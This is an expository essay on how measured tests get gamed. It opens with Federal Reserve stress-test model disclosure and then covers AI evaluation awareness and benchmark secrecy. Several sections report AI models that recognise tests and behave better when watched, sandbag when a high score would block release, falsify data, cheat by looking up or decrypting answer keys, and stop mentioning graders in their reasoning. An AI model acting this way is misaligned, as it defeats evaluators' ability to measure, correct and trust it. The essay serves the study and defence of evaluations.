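Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The larger the estimated loss, the more capital the bank has to keep. Capital is funding from shareholders, which can absorb losses. Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dates annual testing to 2011. In 2019, the Federal Reserve agreed in its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* to disclose more about its models. In October 2025 it proposed to disclose much more, in documentation that would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, as well as the alternatives considered.

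Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. If the models project a 4% loss on some kind of loan and a bank's own staff expect 8%, the test underestimates losses by $400 million for every $10 billion of these loans, by the staff's reckoning. Banks could also buy hedges that improve their test results but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis.

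Such responses could make the test less accurate and the whole banking system riskier. If every bank moves towards the assets for which the models project low losses, they will all suffer when those assets fail. Barr also warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks spend less on their own risk models because they manage their businesses to suit the Federal Reserve's. If a model is secret, its errors about an asset don't attract banks to that asset in the same way.

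In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams show that keeping a test secret deters gaming but can also deter investment that would benefit society. Suppose a sound loan would earn a bank $3 million, failing the test would cost it $20 million, and the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that making the loan would cause it to fail. The expected cost is $4 million, more than the loan would earn, so the bank doesn't lend. The regulator can respond by making the test easier to pass, but Leitner and Williams show that secrecy is still not the best policy if the regulator is uncertain enough about the bank. Their paper doesn't support disclosure in every case either.

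Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says that disclosure will give the public more assurance that the test properly reflects banks' risks. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that bank trade groups argue public comment will make the models more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Outsiders who can read the equations may well find mistakes that the staff missed. Barr replies that banks will point out the mistakes that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the ones that lower them, so most corrections will reduce the requirements.

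Some of the dispute is about changes to the models themselves, not gaming. Barr calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models, applied to the 2024 or 2025 tests, would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, without the banks doing anything. According to the proposal, a change to the model that projects banks' revenue would largely offset this effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last because that model will rely on the banking industry's own estimates. He also complains that the proposal acknowledges gaming will increase but doesn't try to estimate by how much.

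The Federal Reserve Board approved its final stress test rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*; see also TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). It will now invite public comment every year on the recessions it plans to use in the test and on important changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the board will base each bank's capital requirement on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

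A second market shock makes it harder for a bank to pass by protecting itself against a single event, much as a second set of possible weights does in the model of Ederer and colleagues. The second shock helps less if banks know both shocks in advance, because they can prepare for both.

Barr dissented again. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and let supervisors use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, but supervisors would have more discretion. Bank trade groups had sued in December 2024 to limit that discretion and get more say in the process, but they dropped the case after the new rules (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

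It is too early to measure how banks have responded. The board has kept existing requirements in place through 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, so no bank has yet had its requirement set under the new system. If disclosing the models turns out to be a mistake, the board can change them, but it cannot make the published versions secret again.

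## AI systems that recognise a test or look up its answers

Volkswagen's diesels passed their emissions test because they detected laboratory conditions, and an AI system may likewise behave differently when it recognises a test. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because a model may still tell from a question's format or setting that it belongs to a test. For example, a simulated company may look artificial if it has only four employees, one tempting secret and no junk mail. A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test.

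*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or sabotages its work, because a model that recognises the test may be able to behave as the testers want. On a test of ability, recognising the test can't improve a model's score much, though the model could do badly on purpose.

### What recognition does to a score

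Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 40% of test runs and 2% of real runs as tests. In 1,000 test runs, it classifies 600 as real and misbehaves in 60, so the measured misbehaviour rate is 6%. In 1,000 real runs, it classifies 980 as real and misbehaves in 98, so the rate in real use is 9.8%.

If *m* is the rate of misbehaviour in runs the model takes for real and *r* is the share of runs it recognises as tests, the observed rate is *m*(1 − *r*). A model that recognised 95% of test runs would misbehave in 0.5% of them and in 9.8% of runs in real use.

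Someone who knew *r* could correct the result by dividing 6% by 0.6 to recover the 10%. But suppose the model mentions the test in only half of the runs in which it recognises it. An evaluator who discards those 200 runs is left with 60 cases of misbehaviour in 800 runs, or 7.5%, which closes less than half of the gap between 6% and 10%.

The error can also go the other way, because a model may think that harm in a simulation doesn't count. If it misbehaves in 30% of the runs it recognises as tests and 10% of the others, its misbehaviour rate is 18% in the test and 10.4% in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest leading model, sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put it through simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated,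 and AISI doesn't yet know how far this influenced what it did. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the test is much weaker evidence about real use. But the card also reports that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment. For a model like that, the danger in real use could lie in the 2% of runs it mistakes for tests.

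### Asking the model

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They started with 20 questions, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need. For each model, they used a fifth of the records to select the questions, at most five, that best brought out its ability to tell tests from real use. A record's score is the share of the selected questions on which the model's answer indicates a test.

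The AUC for twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The 40% in the example above is the share of tests a model would recognise while working on them, which an AUC doesn't measure.

How well a model appears to recognise tests depends heavily on the wording of the question. On two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% as tests when asked about the motive behind the task, and more than 89% when asked where the task came from. Using questions selected for one model on another could understate the second model's AUC by up to 0.08. The result also depends on which real conversations are used. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, and which model wrote the replies explained 11.25%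 of the variation in scores. A sample made up mostly of Claude conversations would therefore make the same models look better at recognising tests.

Asking about a test may also lead the model to suspect one. This leaves the AUC unchanged if suspicion rises equally for both kinds of record, but it may rise more for one than the other. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, reasoning that a model which can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

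### Reading the model's stated reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can search it for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published results from an experimental part of the training behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This part came before any safety training and rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traces where the remarks came from. On *alignment* tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which the model showed awareness of being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though training had included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not started calling everything an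 alignment test.

Later models more often state that they are aware of being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives 14% for GPT-5. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's figure was 50.6% at maximum effort. Anthropic reports significantly higher stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* covers similar findings by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, which scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60%. These figures come from different tests and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the models.

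Changes in phrasing can also affect how often a model remarks on being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, records about 30% more such remarks than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and a new way of wording them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

The interpretation of Apollo's results for Astra depends heavily on how often the model recognised a test without stating it. In one task, a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and only three days of testing, such low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. For a true rate of 10% to appear as 0.17%, Astra would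 have had to recognise about 98% of the runs as tests and falsify nothing in them. Statements that it was being tested appeared in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's six environments. Recognition at that rate could hide a true rate about twice the measured one, and a much higher true rate would require Astra to have recognised many more tests without stating it.

### Awareness that a model does not state

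Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for silent recognition using probes like the deception probes described earlier. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the model's activations between them. This average gave a direction, and the probe scored other prompts by the position of their activations along it. In all six models they studied, the probe at the best layer had an AUC above 0.7 at distinguishing real conversations from the questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

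The models rarely mentioned that they might be being tested. Each answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and another AI model judging the answers found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. Questions with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. The rank correlation between signal strength and such remarks never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no higher than with random directions.

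However, the probes may have detected differences in style and subject between MASK questions and ordinary conversations rather than awareness. The deception probes often picked up differences of that kind. The AUC of 0.7 is also the best from many layers, some of which did worse than chance. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the evaluation end of the direction, the model usually wrote more about being in a test, so the direction is probably related to that idea. That makes silent recognition plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

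After training, a model may mention being tested far less often, and the reason can be unclear. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 had an incentive to falsify a log. Before safety training, it reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released model, these figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to distinguish the two. During training, the model had also begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it, which the researchers found only by reading many samples by hand. Astra states less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so, according to Transformer, its true rate of awareness may be higher than the rate Apollo measured.

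### Changing the cues

Questioning a model or reading its stated reasoning cannot show whether awareness of being tested changes what it does. Correlations do not reliably show this either. Across Apollo's tests, GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in environments where it mentioned alignment tests more often, but differences between the environments explained the pattern. An environment could be both obviously artificial and easy to behave well in.

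Changing a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same provides better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed the model's remarks about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Awareness did not account for all of the behaviour, perhaps because the model had several motives or still recognised the test after the researchers deleted the remarks.

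Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real requests, and the suppression removed a safeguard it normally has.

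Awareness of being tested doesn't always come with better behaviour. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that a high score will block its release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Between the end of the experimental training and the released o3, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. When OpenAI changed the instructions so that a low score would block release, awareness no longer grew during the experimental training. How aware a model seems may therefore depend on the test's incentives.

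### Looking up the answers

A model may have learned hidden grading rules during training, as Kimi K3.1 apparently did, but a model with tools can also look up answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark for AI agents that search the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) summarises a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key.

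The effect on the published scores was small. Anthropic found three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways and marked them wrong, which lowered its best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 problems, blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those problems again. The agents still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points, mostly for problems the agents could solve legitimately.

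Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark mentioned earlier, has had more trouble. Its organisers distinguish *reward hacking*, where the agent exploits a loophole such as finding a solution online, from *cheating*, where its submitters alter the benchmark or give the agent information about the tasks. ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions in several trials, so the organisers changed the scores for those trials to zero. They also removed OpenBlock's OB-1, which contained stored solutions, and QuantFlow's Pilot. QuantFlow had uploaded the benchmark's tests along with Pilot, which it said was an accident.

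The Terminal-Bench team now requires a full record of every successful trial. An AI judge checks these records for reward hacking, and any trial that contains it scores zero. The organisers take down any submission that involves cheating. Entrants can dispute the judge's findings. The team also plans to publish the judge so that entrants can check their work before submitting it. Publishing it is fairer to honest entrants, but dishonest ones could use it to adjust their cheating until the judge no longer detects it.

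Such behaviour is common in security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models' attempts to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations included searching the internet for solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Accounts differ on whether the agents were seeking a benchmark's answers.

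If enough of a model's successes involve cheating, the treatment of those runs can decide the result. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallows. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

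| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes assumes that it always could have. On BrowseComp, the first assumption would have been wrong for eight out of eleven problems. Leaving the runs out can also bias the result, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and excluding them left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider the figure from any of the three methods robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its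 rivals.

Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed, as Anthropic did, would avoid these assumptions, provided the model didn't find new loopholes. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the test rather than the model. METR saw the model's open misbehaviour as one reassuring sign, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

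### Making tests more realistic

The natural response to evaluation awareness is to make tests look more like real use. Hobbhahn says that Apollo's process for building a test now includes a phase of convincing the model that it isn't being tested. Realism alone may not be enough, he says, because models have false beliefs. Some are confused about the date, so a test set on the correct date can look fake to them. In one test, a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series wouldn't accept that a successor named o4 or o5 could exist, and Apollo had to change the whole setup.

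Hobbhahn's larger worry is that any such fix may make a model's awareness of being tested less visible without reducing it. If designers rewrite a test until the model stops mentioning that it is being tested, they may have found a version the model believes is real, or one where it recognises the test without saying so. This is the earlier problem of choosing one rule out of a thousand by its results. Filtering the training material is not a clear solution either, because in one short training run Apollo and OpenAI left out every example in which the model showed awareness, and awareness still went up.

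### Comparing with real use

OpenAI built a test from real conversations. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn, while another model imitated the responses of the software tools. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. Apollo's figure was 41.1%, but its tasks and method of detection were different. When a version of GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose between each original and Astra's replay, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

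OpenAI's monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 replays by Astra and 73 by Sol, which is 53% fewer for Astra. Stated awareness of being tested can't explain much of this difference. Sol showed such awareness in 2.8% of replays. Even if awareness had prevented all misbehaviour in the runs where either model mentioned it, Astra would still have about 50% fewer flags after correcting for that. For unstated awareness to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to recognise more than half of the replays as tests, and Sol none.

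A replayed conversation may still contain traces of the model that originally took part. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. OpenAI rewrote only the last turn. Its staff's coding tasks may also differ from outside customers' work.

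Ordinary work rarely includes the situations that evaluators most want to examine, such as a chance to sabotage safety research, so they build artificial tests. Evaluators could instead watch for failures in real use after release, when there is no test to recognise, but by then the failures can do real harm. Replaying old tasks avoids that harm, but catching rare failures this way takes a great many tasks. A failure that happens once in a million tasks would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in a replay of 54,218.

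## What private tests cost, and arrangements between public and private

OpenAI built its replay test from its own staff's conversations. Outsiders can't read these, so they can't repeat the test or check whether the monitoring system flagged the right replies. Anyone who relies on a private test has to trust its owner in this way, and the owner may have made mistakes or have a reason to favour one of the companies it tests.

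Some researchers think keeping a test private is worth the drawbacks. According to the notice for a discussion at ICLR, a machine learning conference, contamination is impossible by design if nobody ever releases the benchmark. But to test a model that runs on its developer's servers, somebody has to send the questions there, and the developer may log them. Truong and colleagues think this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams, because pupils have limited memories and are unlikely to pass on much of what they saw.

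### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Most of these difficulties have arisen with FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the collection, and Epoch has published only twelve of them.

OpenAI paid for most of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the questions and solutions for all of them except a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

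Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most of them thought the questions and answers would stay fully private and only Epoch would run the benchmark. OpenAI then reported a record score for o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which it was still developing.

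Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would fit the chosen version to the test just as repeated scoring does.

Epoch AI later compared OpenAI's scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on the rest. It reported the results in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

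| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If access had helped, the scores in the middle column should be higher. On Tier 4 they are much lower, and Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. On Tiers 1–3 they are higher, but chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 points. Epoch reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

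This is fairly reassuring but doesn't rule out an advantage. A difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's on Tier 4 would occur by luck only about 3% of the time, so the 20 held-back problems may be easier, which would hide some of any benefit from having seen the others. The 20 problems are also less private than they were. OpenAI had not received even the questions, but Epoch scored GPT-5.2 Pro by entering problems on the ChatGPT website, which sends them to OpenAI.

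Outsiders also can't resolve disagreements about a private test's scores. When Epoch tested OpenAI's o3-mini, it got different results from those OpenAI had reported. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations, including that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. If the problems had been public, other researchers could have tested these explanations one at a time.

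### Wrong answers in a hidden key

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original total of 350 given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

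If the answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, a model that solves every problem will score only about 67%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that FrontierMath scores rose for all models after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but anyone who used the scores to judge how much mathematics the models could do had underestimated them.

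It is hard to say how much secrecy delayed the discovery. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were public, yet OpenAI's audit of them came only in February 2026, more than a year after researchers had raised concerns. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so publishing all the problems would not have gotten them all checked. But checking a small sample would probably have been enough to reveal the errors. If 42% of the problems have errors, a random dozen will contain about five faulty ones, and the chance of none is roughly one in 700. The dozen that Epoch did publish may not have been typical of the rest.

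The errors in the old key could now help show whether anyone trained on the answers. A model trained on that key may repeat its wrong answers, which a model that worked the problems out would seldom reach. Epoch has both versions of the key, so it could check whether OpenAI's models gave those wrong answers more often than other companies' models did. The comparison matters because a model might make some of the same mistakes as a mathematician without having seen the key.

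Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem when the owner selects questions for being hard. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and tries them on a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. The model gets 190 of the 950 sound questions wrong. It is also marked wrong on about 40 of the 50 faulty ones because its correct answer does not match the key. If the team keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 17%.

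*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a benchmark whose makers selected its private questions in this way. Models have to judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical, and professional linguists chose the sentences that turned out hardest. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.36 with the linguists' judgements, where guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. The linguists checked each other's sentences, which should have removed many faulty ones, and the models may well be this poor at grammar. However, a Finnish speaker who suspects errors in the Finnish answers can't check them, because they are private.

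### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A test with private questions can still give some companies more chances than others. On Chatbot Arena, users type any prompt they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into *Elo ratings*, a method borrowed from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

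*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises the site for letting a few developers test many unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Truong and colleagues mention that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. They also cite the finding that leading companies' models appeared in more matchups and stayed on the site longer than models whose weights anyone can download. A developer whose models appear more often sees more of what the site's users ask and can train for it.

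Testing many versions can raise a published score by luck alone. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and the votes had given each a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 ratings would have been about 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead would be expected to win about 53% of matchups. That advantage is small but could matter among closely ranked models.

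The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that they invite all developers to submit more models and that it isn't unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more. This reasonably answers the complaint about access, provided that every developer knew about private testing and had the resources for it. It doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because if every developer published only the best of 27 models, the leaderboard would mislead readers about all the models on it.

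Counting only votes cast after a model's release would remove the effect of luck, because the developer didn't use those votes to choose which version to release. But a developer would still benefit from learning what Arena voters like. If the 27 versions differed in style and voters preferred the most flattering one, it would keep its advantage in the new votes.

### Private content with a public design

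Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and its design public, and they compare this approach with the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and four AI evaluations.

The SAT is the best example of a test that is partly private and partly public. The College Board keeps current questions confidential and supervises the exam, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An admissions officer can use those studies to judge the exam without seeing a question.

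NIST's face recognition tests also fit fairly well. NIST keeps its photographs secret, often even after a test is over, and publishes its protocols and reports on each product's errors, including differences between demographic groups. Companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which gives all of them the same test. But NIST publishes its scoring rule, which uses standard measures such as how often a product wrongly matches two different people. Under Truong and colleagues' definition, the scoring rule is part of the content and should be private. Publishing it does little harm here, presumably because a company without the photographs can lower its rate of wrong matches mainly by making a better product. The case for hiding a scoring rule is stronger on Chatbot Arena, where flattery might win votes.

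SEAL is a set of leaderboards from Scale AI that uses unpublished questions written by subject experts. Scale excludes models that may have seen the questions through earlier tests. But it also sells training data to AI developers, and that data may include tasks that resemble those in its tests. A client's model could then score well on the tests without anybody at Scale intending to favour it. Epoch AI also has commercial ties to AI developers. Google commissioned its *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which discloses the commission and states that Epoch kept editorial control.

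Stanford publishes almost all of its HELM benchmark, including the questions, the models' answers and the scoring software, but withholds some medical questions to protect patients. Outsiders can repeat the results and find faults in the benchmark, and developers can train on the published questions.

Chatbot Arena is hard to classify as public or private. Truong and colleagues call its prompts highly private because users keep writing new ones, but they also report that the site releases all its prompts. Both can be true if a prompt is private until a user types it and becomes public some time later. In that case, the steady supply of new prompts protects the test.

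Truong and colleagues rate both NIST and Chatbot Arena "moderate" for how public their design is, but they rate NIST higher for trust. NIST has no commercial stake in who wins, so the owner's independence may matter as much as publishing the design. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of a handful of cases, so they aren't enough to establish which matters more.

The proposal also has a weakness. A public design lets outsiders argue about whether a test measures the right thing, but somebody independent has to see the content or its records to find a wrong answer or a leak to a client. Anyone could read what FrontierMath was supposed to measure and how mathematicians vetted the problems, but the errors were in the problems and answers.

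### Opening part of a test

The simplest compromise is to release some of the questions. M-GATE publishes illustrative examples that are not part of the live test. These show what the task looks like but give no direct evidence that the live questions are sound. A random sample of the live questions would be more informative, because faults should be about as common in the sample as in the rest.

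*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) released 24 of the 100 programming tasks in its benchmark. If the 24 had been drawn at random and outsiders found no faults in them, up to about ten of the 76 hidden tasks could still be faulty. With more faulty tasks than that, a random sample of 24 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. Outsiders can also run the released tasks to see whether they get similar scores. However, the released tasks lose their protection against contamination, and the owner may be tempted to release its best ones.

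A cryptographic commitment can help with that temptation. Before testing starts, the owner publishes a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, as Gracia did with the sealed lists of research topics. The owner then can't secretly change the answer key after seeing whose model did well. The fingerprint doesn't show that the answer key is correct or stop the owner from showing the questions to a client.

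If the owner publishes a separate fingerprint for each question instead of one for the whole file, it can reveal a disputed question and keep the others hidden. It should add a long random number to each question and answer before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, somebody who knows a question could find the answer by computing the fingerprint for every plausible answer until one matched. Once the owner has published all the fingerprints, a public lottery can choose which questions to reveal, so the owner can't steer inspectors towards the good ones. When the owner corrects an error, it has to publish a new fingerprint and explain the change.

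Cryptography can also protect public questions. Burkert and colleagues list encrypting the test data as one defence. If the owner posts an encrypted file with its password beside it, people can read the questions but a web crawler collects only scrambled text. This guards against accidental contamination until somebody posts a readable copy.

### Replacing the questions

LiveCodeBench (Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so an evaluator can score each model only on problems newer than its training data. Truong and colleagues cite an early example of why this matters, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If the problems' age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would be on the older problems is about one in 185,000. The tester had chosen easy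 problems from both periods, which makes it less likely that the recent ones were simply harder.

A test made of dated questions doesn't require secrecy or trust in its owner, since anyone can read the questions and repeat the test. But the method depends on accurate training cutoffs, which developers don't guarantee. It also leaves few questions for new models. If a site publishes 30 suitable problems a month, only 60 are available two months after a model's cutoff, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Models with different cutoffs are also tested on different problems, so a newer model may look worse because recent contests were harder.

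Newly written questions can also overlap with published research. While solving one of FrontierMath's private problems, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

Owners can produce new questions more cheaply by generating them from templates, for instance by changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem. Exact copies of earlier questions in the training data then help a model much less. But a mistake in the template affects every question made from it, and a developer who knows the template can generate unlimited training questions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on large numbers of similar puzzles undermined its earlier benchmarks. Generated questions are therefore better for measuring whether a model has mastered a known type of problem than whether it can handle unfamiliar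 ones.

Some benchmarks replace questions with ones that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. The scheme would also collect faulty questions unless somebody checks them carefully, as the earlier example of 1,000 questions suggests.

An owner can keep a set of questions private for a while, then retire and publish it so that readers can look for wrong answers and recalculate the old scores. Readers may find mistakes only after investors or governments have acted on the scores, but an owner who knows that the questions will become public has a reason to check them early. The owner also has to keep paying for new questions. Vrdoljak and colleagues needed 39 engineers to write their tasks, and the 100 tasks that survived review and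 selection came from 17 of those engineers.

Scores on the new set may not be comparable with scores on the old one. Running some of the same models on both sets shows how much of a change comes from the questions, as long as the old models are still available. Rankings may last better than scores. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute built ImageNot, an image dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but is otherwise as different as they could make it. Popular types of image classifier ranked in the same order on both. But rankings don't always carry over, since the detectors of fake video discussed earlier changed order when the test changed.

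### Controlling who runs the test

Limits on submissions slow the leak of information through scores, and the Ladder slows it further by not reporting small improvements. A developer's logs can still record the whole test in a single run. A limit on private attempts would also have reduced the role of luck in choosing among 27 versions of Llama 4. An owner who doesn't want a strict limit could publish how many versions each developer tried, so that readers can allow for the effect of choosing the best one.

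An independent body can hold the questions and run the tests, as NIST does for face recognition and did for the trojan detectors in TrojAI. The body can check for faulty questions and treat all entrants alike, and entrants who hand over their software don't see the questions. Most developers of leading language models won't hand over theirs, so the body has to send the questions to their servers. It can ask the developers to promise not to keep the questions or train on them, but it can't easily check that they complied.

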